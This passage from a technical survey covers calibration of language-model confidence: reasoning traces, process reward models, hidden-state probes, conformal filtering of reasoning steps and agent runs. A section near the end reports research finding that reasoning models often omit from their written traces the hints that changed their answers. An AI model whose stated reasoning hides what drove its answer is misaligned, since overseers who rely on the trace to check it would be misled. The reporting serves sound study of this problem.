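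They explain the supposed drift by *lock-in*, in which the model commits to an answer early and each further step of reasoning adds support for it. Their proofs assume that the first answer never changes, but they accept that real models revise their answers, which helps explain the rise in accuracy. They also propose stopping the reasoning when stated confidence is more than about 0.10 above an independent estimate of accuracy, such as agreement between repeated answers. They didn't test this rule, and it would fail when the model repeatedly gives the same wrong answer.

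### Token probabilities after a reasoning trace

There is better evidence that early commitment distorts token probabilities. Suppose that a model, asked where Mary Anning died, writes ten reasoning traces. Six conclude that she died in Lyme Regis and four that she died in London. Once a trace has ended with "so she died in London", the model may give "London" a probability of 0.99 as its final answer. Formally,

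P(answer | question) = Σ P(trace | question) · P(answer | question, trace),

where the sum runs over all possible traces. A system that reads token probabilities after one trace sees only the last factor, which is close to 1 for whatever conclusion the trace has reached. The real uncertainty is in which trace the model happened to write. Sampling ten traces recovers it, because only six of the ten final answers agree.

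Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested this on models that answer questions about images. They compared two versions of Qwen3-VL-8B, one of them trained to reason, using three measures of confidence: the probability of the answer's tokens, a yes-or-no self-check like P(True), and the share of ten sampled answers that agreed with the most common one.

The table gives the prediction-rejection ratio, where 0 is a random ranking and 1 is a perfect one. Each cell shows the ordinary version's score first and the reasoning version's second.

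| Task | Accuracy | Token probability | Self-check | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 79.3% → 77.2% | 0.71 → 0.12 | 0.71 → 0.54 | 0.53 → 0.22 |
| Questions needing outside knowledge (OK-VQA) | 55.9% → 56.0% | 0.53 → 0.11 | 0.47 → 0.19 | 0.44 → 0.50 |
| Expert questions (MMMU-Pro) | 38.1% → 56.6% | 0.45 → 0.36 | 0.38 → 0.11 | 0.11 → 0.46 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 63.6% → 80.3% | 0.43 → 0.01 | 0.47 → 0.29 | 0.35 → 0.77 |

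On visual mathematics, the reasoning version was much more accurate, but its token probabilities were almost useless for finding errors. Agreement between samples became by far the best signal. In identifying pet breeds, where reasoning didn't improve accuracy, agreement also became less informative. If the model misreads an image the same way each time, its samples will agree on the wrong breed.

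The self-check got worse on all four tasks in the reasoning version. When Welch and colleagues prompted the ordinary version to reason, the self-check improved on visual mathematics (0.47 to 0.56) and slightly on the expert questions, but fell from 0.71 to 0.31 on pet breeds. These figures measure how well a yes-or-no probability ranks answers, so they don't contradict the better calibration of confidences stated as numbers. Token-based measures didn't always get worse either. Averaging the answers' log-probabilities over ten samples ranked answers to the expert questions better in the reasoning version (0.56) than in the ordinary version (0.45).

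To check whether the traces were giving away the answer, Welch and colleagues took 3,900 of the prompted model's answers to outside-knowledge questions. They masked every mention of the final answer in the trace, then recalculated the answer's probability. The rejection ratio rose from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 the model achieved without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. The answers didn't change, so the improvement came entirely from the probabilities. The method worked less well in mathematics, where masking random tokens made the ranking much worse, perhaps because it disrupted the calculations.

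Confidence was lower on longer traces, so length alone doesn't explain the inflated probabilities. Confidence rose with how often the trace mentioned the answer, even when the answer was wrong. Michael and colleagues noticed the same problem when they compared stated confidences with token probabilities. If a model's reasoning had already named option C, the probability of "C" in its final answer was no longer a fair measure of its confidence.

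The results on images may not carry over fully to text, but *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports a similar main finding, stated in its title, for long scientific answers. Its questions range from fact retrieval to multi-step symbolic reasoning, and the steps within an answer depend on one another. The benchmark evaluates confidence only for the answer as a whole, so it doesn't show which step to check.

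Measuring agreement between samples also takes a lot of computation for reasoning models, because each additional sample requires a complete trace. Running the samples in parallel saves time but not computation.

### Phrases that accompany high confidence

Ozaki, Hashimoto and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying Influential N-grams in Confidence Calibration via Regression Analysis*, looked for wording in reasoning traces that is associated with high confidence. They gave nine open models 21,500 multiple-choice questions on mathematics, science and reading. After each trace, they added "So, the answer is" and took the probability of the chosen option as the model's confidence. Reasoning traces tend to inflate this kind of confidence.

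A regression then related confidence to sequences of one to five words. In a Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, "options hmm" was associated with high confidence and "really stuck" with low confidence. The same phrase was often associated with high confidence in one model and low confidence in another.

To test whether certain phrases cause overconfidence, Ozaki and colleagues told each model to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, then separately told it to use them. If the phrases cause overconfidence, avoiding them should reduce the calibration error and using them should increase it. Both instructions reduced the error in five of the nine models. For Qwen3, it fell from 0.198 to 0.166 when the model was told to avoid the phrases and to 0.167 when it was told to use them. Ozaki and colleagues conclude that the phrases have a causal effect, but the results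 are at least as consistent with the extra instructions changing the models' reasoning in some other way.

Among the reasoning models, calibration improved most in a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs, whose calibration error fell from 0.245 to 0.079 when it avoided the phrases. But its accuracy also fell from 62% to 25%, about what random guessing would achieve with four options, and its AUROC fell from 0.69 to 0.53. Its calibration improved mainly because it was less confident in answers that were much worse.

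### Confidence before and after thinking

Training can address stated confidence more directly. RLCR, described earlier, trains a model to state one confidence after answering. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) has the model state one confidence before the reasoning trace and another after the answer, because the model has different information at each point.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 6 of 10 attempts. Before it starts an attempt, its best confidence is 0.6. After the attempt, it can take its own work into account, so its confidence should be higher if the solution looks sound and lower if it doesn't. If the model is calibrated both before and after, its confidence after an attempt will still average 0.6 over many attempts, so thinking shouldn't raise its confidence on average.

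CALIBER uses a different training target for each. With N attempts at the same problem and c_i = 1 if attempt i is correct, the targets are

before thinking: (1/N) · Σ c_j

after answering: c_i.

The reward for each confidence is one minus its squared distance from the target. The model also earns a point for a correct answer and another for the right format.

Training on all these rewards from the start failed, much as Liu and Wang's combined reward had. The first confidences collapsed to a few values. The target for the first confidence is the same in every attempt at a problem, so if the model states similar first confidences each time, the reward for them barely varies and the other rewards dominate. Finlay and colleagues solved this by initially training only the first confidence and the format.

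The researchers tested CALIBER on two models, with 7 billion and 30 billion parameters, and compared it with simplified versions of earlier methods. The table shows the results on held-out mathematics problems. CALIBER's figures are for the confidence the model states after answering.

| Method | When it asks for a confidence | Training target | ECE, 7B | AUROC, 7B | ECE, 30B | AUROC, 30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
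| Correctness reward only | After | None | 0.211 | 0.50 | 0.162 | 0.53 |
| RLCR | After | This attempt | 0.092 | 0.75 | 0.029 | 0.81 |
| COREA-lite | After | All attempts | 0.079 | 0.79 | 0.039 | 0.79 |
| CoCA-lite | Before | All attempts | 0.070 | 0.68 | 0.023 | 0.51 |
| DCPO-lite | After | A mixture of both | 0.059 | 0.78 | 0.027 | 0.81 |
| CALIBER | Before and after | One for each | 0.028 | 0.81 | 0.022 | 0.80 |

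As in the RLCR experiments, the 7B model rewarded only for correct answers had the same calibration error as a model that always states 100% confidence. CALIBER clearly reduced this error, and its accuracy was only 0.9 points lower.

For the 30B model, CALIBER's advantage over RLCR and DCPO-lite is too small to mean much. CoCA-lite had almost the same calibration error as CALIBER, but its AUROC was close to chance, and its Brier score of 0.143 is about what it would get by always giving a confidence equal to its overall accuracy. Finlay and colleagues chose the best checkpoint for each method on the same problems they report, so all of these results are probably somewhat better than they would be on new problems.

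CALIBER's benefits are clearer on other kinds of question. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, CALIBER's 30B model had an ECE of 0.025, compared with 0.090 for the best alternative. On SimpleQA, a set of questions about obscure facts, it was right about 5% of the time and had an ECE of 0.399. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence was about 45%. The 30B model trained only for correctness had an ECE of 0.942 on SimpleQA, so it must have assigned almost full confidence to answers that were nearly always wrong.

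The second confidence responds only slightly to the model's work. On the three question sets outside mathematics, the 7B model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points after correct answers and lowered it by 3.6 points after wrong ones.

Finlay and colleagues also swapped the two targets. The original assignment gave a lower ECE for both models on all three outside question sets, but on mathematics the swapped version had a slightly lower ECE for the 7B model (0.024 against 0.028). The training schedule may have affected the 30B comparison, because the swapped version's initial period is described as 400 steps, compared with 100 in CALIBER.

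Both confidences still refer to a final answer. How a model's confidence changes at particular steps within the trace is a separate question.

### When the answer is a list

When a question has several correct answers, a model can be right about every answer it lists but wrong to think the list is complete. For example, three sets of different whole numbers from 1 to 5 add up to 6: {1, 5}, {2, 4} and {1, 2, 3}. If a model lists only two of these and says there are no others, both answers are correct but the claim that there are no others is false.

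In *Beware of Reasoning Overconfidence*, Guan, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark of 1,700 problems in which a model has to find every solution. One task is to find all course timetables without conflicts, and the other is to find all subsets of a set of integers that add up to a target. A program worked out every solution in advance. The models stated a confidence from 0 to 100 in their whole list, and Guan and colleagues compared it with recall, the share of all solutions found.

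Models that reasoned only briefly had calibration errors above 0.78 in every model family. Reasoning models did better, with an error below 0.10 for OpenAI's o4-mini but still above 0.56 for Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1. As problems became more complex, the reasoning models lowered their confidence, while the others stayed confident as their recall fell. Only the Qwen3-8B comparison tested the same model with thinking mode on and off. The DeepSeek and OpenAI comparisons paired different models, so their results may also reflect differences other than reasoning.

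Whether Qwen3-8B in thinking mode was overconfident on the integer task depends on which claim its confidence refers to. It found only 21% of all solutions, but 86% of those it listed were correct. Its calibration error of 0.68 implies an average confidence of about 90%, assuming that confidence exceeded recall throughout. That would be nearly right on average if it refers to whether each listed solution is correct, but far too high if it refers to whether the list is complete. On timetables, the same calculation gives an average confidence of about 87%. This was too high on either reading, since 55% of the listed solutions were correct and the model found only 10% of all solutions.

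Guan and colleagues interrupted the reasoning at different points and found that more rounds of reflection raised recall and lowered confidence. For models that reasoned only briefly, adding "Wait, there may be other solutions" after the first answer also improved recall. Changing the randomness of the sampling made little difference.

Combining the solutions from 32 traces by Qwen3-8B raised recall from 10% to 50% on timetables and from 21% to 51% on integers, but on the integer task the share of listed solutions that were correct fell from 86% to 73%. The calibration error stayed above 0.64 on both tasks, even though the combined confidence took into account how often each solution appeared. A system that attaches confidences to claims would therefore need a separate confidence for the claim that a list is complete, which may not be stated in the text.

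## Confidence in the intermediate steps of a reasoning chain

The steps of a reasoning trace are harder to score than the claims in a biography, partly because a trace mixes several kinds of statement.

Reasoning traces contain recalled facts, such as the formula for the area of an ellipse, and deductions from earlier lines. They also contain plans such as "Let me try induction", which is neither true nor false but suggests that induction will work. Some lines are guesses that the model withdraws a few lines later, and a scoring system has to decide whether to count these as errors. Abbasli and colleagues found that extracting claims from DeepSeek-R1's full traces produced many intermediate claims with poorly calibrated confidences, and that averaging these confidences gave a less informative signal about the final answer. They recommend extracting claims only from the final answer, which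 avoids the problem but leaves the reasoning unchecked.

### Two confidences for the same step

*Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) discusses a problem in which the points (2, −5), (p, −14), (p + 2, −17) and (13, q) lie on one line, and the model has to find p + q. The model correctly works out that the slope is −3/2 and that p is 8. It then sets (q + 5)/11 equal to −3/2, but gets q = −16.5 instead of −21.5, and concludes that p + q = 8 + (−16.5) = −8.5. The last step is correct given its premises, but its conclusion is false because it uses the wrong value of q.

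The confidence given for a step can mean the probability that the step is right if all earlier steps are right, or the probability that it is right outright. Suppose that the first kind of probability is 0.9 for step two of a five-step proof and 0.98 for each other step. If an error makes every later step wrong, the probability that a step is right outright is the product of these probabilities up to and including that step.

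| Step | Right, given that earlier steps are right | Right outright |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.83 |

The middle column helps a reader find the likely mistake, because step two stands out. The right-hand column is the one to use for deciding whether to rely on the conclusion, but it is a poor guide to where the mistake is, because its lowest number belongs to a step that is probably fine.

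The 0.83 is also a worst case. If step five doesn't use step two, the confidence in step five rises to 0.98⁴, or 0.92. A false premise can lead to a true conclusion by luck, and a reasoning model may correct its mistake.

For some steps, only the conditional reading makes sense. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) gives the proof that √2 is irrational as an example. In that proof, "p² is even" is valid only if the proof has already stated that p² = 2q². The proof then shows that no such whole numbers p and q exist, so nobody could check "p² is even" against a source.

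Researchers combine step scores in different ways. *Better Process Supervision with Bi-directional Rewarding Signals* (2025) multiplies them, while *VersaPRM* (2025) lists the minimum, the last score and the average. For the five-step proof, the conditional scores have a product of 0.83, a minimum of 0.90, a last score of 0.98 and an average of 0.96. Only the product is the chance that the whole proof is right, and it can't exceed the minimum. *Uncertainty Quantification in LLM Agents* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2026) expresses this relation in terms of uncertainty, where the uncertainty of the worst step can't exceed the sum over all steps. Multiplying works only with conditional scores. If the scores already allow for earlier errors, as in the right-hand column, multiplying them counts those errors repeatedly and gives 0.53.

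### Models that score each step

A *process reward model* (PRM) is a model trained to score each step of a solution, usually between 0 and 1. Developers use it to choose the best of several solutions, or to abandon unpromising ones early.

Early process reward models (PRMs) were trained on individual steps that people had marked right or wrong. *FunPRM* (2026), which describes a PRM for computer programs, notes that human labeling is prohibitively expensive at scale. Many developers therefore have a language model continue the solution from a step several times, and label the step with the share of continuations that reach the known answer.

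Human and sampled labels measure different things. Suppose a model continues the line problem 16 times from the false step q = −16.5 and corrects the error in four of them. The step's sampled label is then 0.25, although a human would mark the step as wrong. A correct first step in a very hard problem might get 0.05. Sampled labels estimate the chance that a particular model will finish correctly from a given step, which is neither of the two confidences in the table. *A Survey of Frontiers in LLM Reasoning* (2025) points out that human labels don't make the PRM depend on one particular model.

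Sampled labels are also noisy. If the true chance of success is 0.5, the share of successes in 16 continuations has a standard deviation of 0.125. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) therefore introduces BetaPRM, which predicts a probability distribution for the chance of success. The distribution's mean serves as the usual score, and its width shows how reliable that score is.

### Calibration of the step scores

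*Know What You Don't Know* (Park, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) compared PRM scores with how often models succeeded from each step. The tests used MATH500, whose problems are similar to the PRM's training data, and the harder AIME competition problems from 2024 and 2025. The PRMs tended to be too optimistic, especially on hard problems and with weak models. Park and colleagues then retrained the last layer of the PRM on 500 other problems to predict low, middle and high estimates of the chance of success. The table shows three of the six models tested, all with the same PRM.

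| Model solving the problems | ECE on MATH500, before → after | ECE on AIME, before → after | Accuracy on AIME, one attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.279 → 0.094 | 0.236 → 0.004 | 0.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 0.098 → 0.086 | 0.355 → 0.098 | 8.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 0.110 → 0.086 | 0.508 → 0.069 | 14.1% |

The improvement on AIME shows that the retrained PRM learned to give low scores on hard problems, but not that it could tell good steps from bad ones. Llama 3.2 1B almost never solves an AIME problem, so a PRM that gave every step a score of zero would also have a calibration error near 0.004. Simpler corrections such as temperature scaling typically failed on AIME because they apply the same adjustment to every score regardless of the problem.

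Calibration makes no difference when a PRM only ranks solutions. It matters when a system uses the score to decide how many solutions to generate. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the number of attempts needed for a probability C of at least one success is

N = ln(1 − C) / ln(1 − p), rounded up.

For C = 0.99, that is 2 attempts if p is 0.9 and 13 if p is 0.3. If a PRM gave 0.9 when p was 0.3, the system would stop after two attempts, with only a 51% chance of success. Park and colleagues observed this problem with a Llama model trained on DeepSeek-R1's outputs. On MATH500, the model's accuracy was 67% with one attempt and 82% with the best of 64. The original PRM overestimated p so much that the system made about one attempt per problem and stayed at 67%. With the calibrated PRM, the system reached 80% with about a third of the 64 attempts.

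Some of the optimism arises because a PRM doesn't know which model will continue the solution. Qiao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief*, split the error into two parts. If model A produced the training labels and model B is now solving the problem, then

score − success(B) = [score − success(A)] + [success(A) − success(B)].

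Suppose the PRM scores a step at 0.85, but A would succeed from that step 80% of the time and B only 40%. As an estimate of B's success rate, the score is too high by 0.45, of which 0.05 comes from imperfect training and 0.40 from the change of model. More labels from A would reduce only the 0.05.

Qiao and colleagues train several scoring heads on one network, give more weight to those that fit held-out data, and then shift the weight towards the lower scores. On four sets of questions about images, this reduced the average calibration error from 0.257 to 0.186. BetaPRM had an error of 0.286, worse than the ordinary PRM. Accuracy in choosing the best of 16 solutions rose only from 55.0% to 56.5%. Favouring low scores assumes that the PRM's scores are too high, so it could make calibration worse if the new model were stronger than the one that produced the labels.

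*The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (2026) reports that PRMs often give high scores to plausible but wrong steps. It attributes this partly to training data that contains far more correct steps than wrong ones, because even a failed solution usually has many correct steps before the first decisive error.

A general-purpose judge may do better. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) describes a language model trained to read a solution up to step k and give a calibrated yes-or-no judgement of whether step k is correct. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematical solutions with labelled errors, the judge had an AUROC of 0.972, compared with 0.954 for a dedicated PRM. Adjusting its scores with only 100 labels reduced its calibration error from 0.073 to 0.011. Both errors are far smaller than those in the tests by Park and by Qiao, but the judge estimates something different. Whether a written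 step is correct doesn't depend on which model continues the solution, so the judge avoids the second part of Qiao and colleagues' error.

### Reading correctness from hidden states

Whereas a PRM reads the text of a solution, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained small classifiers on the reasoning model's hidden states. They split each trace where the model wrote words such as "wait" or "alternatively", which often mark a new attempt. Gemini 2.0 Flash found the answer that each part had reached and compared it with the correct one. The classifiers learned to use the hidden state at the end of each part to predict whether its answer was right, and in many cases a linear probe was enough.

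The labels mark whether each intermediate answer to the whole problem is correct, so a part that reaches the right answer through a mistake counts as correct. The method therefore can't show whether a probe would detect an individual wrong step.

Zhang and colleagues tested six open reasoning models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of logic puzzles. When a probe was trained and tested on problems from the same source, its calibration error was between 0.01 and 0.14. For QwQ-32B on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the error was only 0.03, but the probe classified almost every answer as correct. Its Brier score of 0.13 was barely better than the 0.14 it would have scored by giving every answer the same confidence.

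The next table shows how probes for R1-Distill-Llama-8B performed on other kinds of problem. Each cell gives the AUROC and then the ECE.

| Training data | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same source as the test | 0.82 / 0.05 | 0.84 / 0.03 | 0.80 / 0.10 | 0.67 / 0.07 |
| GSM8K | – | 0.80 / 0.08 | 0.69 / 0.25 | 0.56 / 0.10 |
| MATH | 0.83 / 0.04 | – | 0.76 / 0.28 | 0.63 / 0.08 |
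| Logic puzzles | 0.77 / 0.17 | 0.74 / 0.19 | 0.81 / 0.31 | – |

Probes transferred well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME, the probe trained on logic puzzles ranked answers as well as the one trained on AIME, but its calibration error was three times as high. A probe can therefore still rank answers well on harder problems when its scores are no longer reliable as probabilities. The AIME figures are uncertain because they come from 323 intermediate answers to only 30 problems. The AUROC also pools answers from different problems, so a probe could do well partly by recognising hard problems.

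The hidden states contain some of this information before the model has written its answer. A tenth of the way through a part, the probe's accuracy on MATH was about 14 points below its peak of 79%, and near the end it was about 5 points below. Early accuracy alone is weak evidence, because 77% of the intermediate answers in the training data were right, so always predicting "correct" would have done about as well. The AUROC also rose towards the end, which is better evidence that the probe responds to the reasoning.

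### Keeping only supported steps

Conformal factuality removes doubtful claims until the remaining ones have a chosen probability of all being correct, but it treats each claim separately. In the line problem, it removed the true statement that the slope also equals −9/(p − 2) but kept the equation that depends on it. Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore aim for *coherent factuality*, which requires every claim to follow from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it.

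Their method has four steps:

1. GPT-4o draws a graph that links each claim to the earlier claims it rests on.
2. Each claim gets a risk score, based on how many of five resampled answers leave it out.
3. For each possible threshold, the system keeps the claims whose risk is low enough, then removes any claim that has lost something it rests on, directly or through other claims.
4. Labelled answers show how high the threshold can go before an error gets through. The conformal rule turns these values into one threshold for new answers.

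In the five-step proof, a filter that scored steps separately might remove step two and keep the other four. If steps three to five depend on step two, the new method removes them as well, leaving only step one. The method keeps step three if that step depends only on step one.

With n labelled answers and a permitted error rate α,

1 − α ≤ Pr(the filtered answer is coherently factual) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

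The lower limit holds even if the graphs are poor, as long as new answers resemble the labelled ones. The upper limit, which ensures that the filter isn't needlessly strict, requires good graphs. For one set of labels, annotators judged whether each claim would be true if everything it depends on were true. A filtered answer passes if all its claims pass and nothing they depend on is missing, so these conditional labels for individual steps support a guarantee about the whole text.

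On competition mathematics problems, the method made 90% of the filtered answers coherently factual while keeping close to 80% of the claims. At 85%, it kept nearly 90% of the claims. The older method missed its target under the stricter definition. Filtered answers also helped GPT models do better when they tried the problems again. With a target of 95%, the error rate fell from 28% to 10% when the model filled in the gaps of a coherent answer, but only to 26% with the older method's answers. With a target of 90%, the error rates were closer, at 11% with coherent answers and 17% with the older method's. The sample is small because Rubin-Toles and colleagues reused Mohri and Hashimoto's problems.

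The graph can also improve the risk scores. In one version, a claim's adjusted risk is the average of its original risk and the median risk of the claims that depend on it. A claim with a risk of 0.4 whose dependent claims have a median risk of 0.2 gets an adjusted risk of 0.3. This adjustment can change how claims rank within an answer, and it let the filter keep more claims when the permitted error rate was low.

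This approach is hardest to apply to long traces. GPT-4o had trouble drawing graphs for long answers with many claims, and the answers in these tests were much shorter than a typical reasoning trace. A simple alternative is to assume that every step depends on all earlier ones. On the mathematics problems, this mostly kept fewer claims, because one doubtful step removes everything after it. The graph approach also has little use outside reasoning. When Rubin-Toles and colleagues tried it on biographies, the graphs were nonsensical and contained loops.

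### Arguments without an answer key

Labels from sampled continuations need a known final answer. A long scientific or legal argument often has none, so the labels have to come from people or from a judge model that assesses the steps directly.

*Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) applies the graph approach to scientific text. It keeps the assumption that a claim which follows from some information still follows when more good information is added. This is true of mathematical proofs but often not of empirical arguments. A trial may support the claim that a drug works until a larger trial finds no effect, even if both reports are accurate. Whether a step is supported can then depend on what the text leaves out, and a graph of the claims in the text can't show that.

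A proof assistant such as Lean can check a formal proof without human judgement, accepting it only if every step follows from the axioms and earlier results. This could supply exact step labels, much as the programs in SALT do for lists of numbers. But the labels apply to the formal version, and translating a step from ordinary mathematical English can change its meaning. Failing to formalise a step also doesn't show that it is false. Most arguments outside mathematics can't be formalised at all.

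Rubin-Toles and colleagues suggest computer programs as another suitable area because a compiler can check whether each part has what it needs, but compiling is a weak test of correctness. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* reports that its calibration transferred between subjects but not to code, and explains that a judge that reads a program without running it can't detect the unusual input that makes it fail.

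### Whether the trace shows how the model reached its answer

A common objection to assigning confidence to individual steps is that a written trace may not reflect the computation that produced the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions and examined the cases where a hint changed the model's choice. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

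The probe results are weaker evidence of a similar gap. Zhang and colleagues stopped R1-Distill-Llama-8B as soon as a probe gave an intermediate answer a confidence above 0.9. Accuracy on MATH stayed at 88.6%, and the model wrote 19% fewer tokens. Much of the checking after a confident answer therefore had no effect on accuracy, although it reads as if the question were still open. A reader who judged the model's certainty from the text alone would underestimate it.

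If the model didn't rely on a doubtful step, low confidence in that step is weak evidence that the final answer is wrong. When the answer is wrong, the lowest-scoring step may not be the cause, so this needs to be tested, for example by correcting the step and having the model continue from there.

Whether a step is true doesn't depend on whether the model used it. In the line problem, q = −16.5 is false even if the model didn't use it to reach −8.5, and a student who copies the solution will copy the mistake. A mathematician checking a proof also needs to know whether each line follows from the others, however the model came up with them.

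But confidence estimates can only cover what the model has written. In the experiment with hints, a trace could leave out the hint that decided the answer, so that hint would have no confidence estimate even if every written step were true and had a well-calibrated one.

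## Confidence over the course of an agent's work

Suppose a customer asks an agent to move a flight from Monday to Tuesday. The agent searches for Tuesday seats, cancels the Monday ticket, books a new one and reports that the change is complete. The search tool may return wrong results, or the seat list may be out of date by the time the agent books. If the agent searched for the wrong day, it can search again, but it may be unable to get the cancelled ticket back. An agent's confidence therefore has to account for conditions outside the model, which can change between steps, and the agent has to estimate it before taking an action that cannot be undone.

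Oh and colleagues describe an agent's run as a sequence of actions and observations, where an observation is anything that a tool or a user returns. They write the total uncertainty as

U(run) = U(request) + Σ [U(action i | history) + U(observation i | action i, current state)].

If U is entropy, this follows from the chain rule of probability. Most existing methods measure only the action terms. The observation terms are harder to estimate because an agent's probabilities are a poor guide to what others will write. Oh and colleagues tested this on τ²-bench, a set of customer-service tasks with simulated users. The agent's model assigned markedly different probabilities to the users' messages than the model playing the users did.

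Total uncertainty also predicts success poorly. No step can lower the total, so asking the customer which Tuesday flight they prefer raises it, even though the answer makes a correct booking more likely. High uncertainty about the next action may mean only that several actions would work equally well.

### Steps and whole runs

Users mainly want to know whether the task will succeed. Let Y_t be 1 if step t achieves its own goal and 0 if it fails, and let Y be 1 if the whole task succeeds. The agent gives step t a confidence c_t and, after that step, gives the whole task a confidence R_t. Lin and colleagues define two kinds of calibration:

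step-level: Pr(Y_t = 1 | c_t = p) = p

trajectory-level: Pr(Y = 1 | R_t = r) = r, for each step number t separately.

The second condition applies separately at each step number t, across all runs that last at least t steps, so overconfidence late in a run can't cancel underconfidence early on.

Multiplying an agent's step confidences can give the wrong confidence for the whole task, even when every step confidence is perfectly calibrated. Lin and colleagues give an example in which two steps must both succeed and a single toss of a fair coin decides both. If both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails, each succeeds half the time, so a confidence of 1/2 in each is calibrated and the product is 1/4, but the task succeeds half the time. If instead the first step succeeds only on heads and the second only on tails, each step still succeeds half the time and the product is still 1/4, but the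 task never succeeds.

For two steps with success rates p₁ and p₂, the exact result is

Pr(both succeed) = p₁p₂ + Cov(Y₁, Y₂), where Cov(Y₁, Y₂) = ρ · √(p₁(1 − p₁)) · √(p₂(1 − p₂))

and ρ is the correlation between the two outcomes. In the coin example the covariance is ρ/4, so the joint success rate is 1/2 when ρ is 1 and 0 when ρ is −1.

In longer runs, the chance that every step succeeds can depend heavily on whether failures tend to occur together. If an agent takes twenty steps and each succeeds 98% of the time, the chance that all succeed is 0.98²⁰, or 67%, when the steps are independent. If the steps always succeed or fail together, for instance because they all use the same login, the chance is 98%. If no run ever contains more than one failure, it is 60%. A confidence of 98% in each step would be calibrated in all three cases.

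Lin and colleagues measured this dependence in ALFWorld, a simulated household where an agent does tasks such as finding and moving objects. A hand-written planning program made a plan for reaching the goal from the agent's current position, and a step counted as correct if it didn't make the remaining plan longer. For the model Qwen3.5-9B, multiplying the success rates of the first twenty steps gave 0.49, but the agent actually got through all twenty without a wrong step at a rate of 0.62.

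Overconfidence in individual steps can matter more than dependence between steps. If an agent states 0.95 confidence in each of four independent steps that succeed 80% of the time, the product is 0.81, but the true rate at which all four succeed is 0.41, so a gap of 0.15 per step grows to 0.40. In another experiment by Lin and colleagues, a single model answered chains of four unrelated questions. Calibration errors of 0.16 to 0.20 on single answers grew to 0.36 to 0.53 when the confidences were multiplied. In the one condition where errors were measurably correlated, step overconfidence accounted for a difference of 0.468 and dependence for only 0.048.

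### When an agent can repair a failed step

All these products assume that one failed step ruins the task, so that Y is the product of the Y_t. But agents often recover from a failed step by retrying the tool call or changing the plan. Suppose the agent with twenty independent steps repairs half of its failures. Then only 1% of steps stay broken, and the task succeeds with probability 0.99²⁰, or about 0.82. The original step confidences of 0.98 are still calibrated, but their product of 0.67 is now too low.

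One way to make the product of step confidences match the confidence in the whole task again is to change what counts as a successful step. Lin and colleagues consider counting a step as successful as long as the task can still be completed. In the coin example where the task never succeeds, the first step would then always count as a failure, because the second is bound to fail whenever the first achieves its own goal. A confidence of 1/2 in the first step would therefore no longer be calibrated. But judging whether a task can still be completed is as hard as forecasting its success. Process reward models trained on sampled continuations face a similar problem.

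In the ALFWorld runs, repair is common but often comes too late. The table covers runs that had at least one wrong step and were limited to 50 steps.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Runs with a wrong step | 201 of 512 | 258 of 416 |
| Average position of the first wrong step | 35% of the way through | 20% of the way through |
| Average stated confidence in that step | 0.86 | 0.84 |
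| Agent later got back to the earlier distance from the goal | 60% | 63% |
| Task succeeded | 10% | 8% |

Lin and colleagues attribute the low success rates to the steps that the agents spent undoing the damage. A wrong step did not always make a run fail, though, and runs could also fail without one. Qwen3.5-9B succeeded in 51% of all runs, which implies that about 68 of its 311 runs without a marked error failed. A step that leaves the agent no closer to the goal counts as correct, so an agent can use up all 50 steps without making an error.

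### Calibration at checkpoints

Comparing the forecast R_t with the final outcome avoids these assumptions about steps. Lin and colleagues propose the *trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error* (TC-ECE), which is the ordinary ECE computed on forecasts from checkpoints along many runs, with the success of the whole run as the outcome. A run with ten checkpoints therefore counts ten times. Margins of error have to be computed by resampling whole runs, just as whole answers are resampled when several claims come from one answer.

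TC-ECE is weaker than trajectory-level calibration because it pools forecasts from all steps. Suppose an agent always forecasts 0.6, and there are equal numbers of early and late checkpoints. If 80% of the early checkpoints and 40% of the late ones belong to successful runs, the pooled success rate is 0.6 and the TC-ECE is zero, although every forecast differs from the success rate at its stage by 0.2. Lin and colleagues therefore also report the signed gap, the average forecast minus the success rate at a given stage.

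Agents gave a forecast at every step on two tasks. In HotpotQA, an agent searched a small collection of documents to answer each of 300 questions in at most six steps. In ALFWorld, an agent had up to 50 steps, and the early and late gaps in the table below cover the first ten and last ten of those. The last column compares the agents' forecasts with a baseline that uses only the step number.

| Model and task | Success rate | TC-ECE of stated forecasts | Early gap | Late gap | Better at ranking |
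|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, HotpotQA | 65.7% | 0.125 | −0.10 | +0.29 | No clear difference |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, HotpotQA | 71.7% | 0.248 | +0.25 | +0.61 | Stated forecasts |
| Qwen3.5-9B, ALFWorld | 51.4% | 0.209 | −0.12 | +0.42 | Step number |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ALFWorld | 31.7% | 0.650 | +0.30 | +0.83 | Step number |

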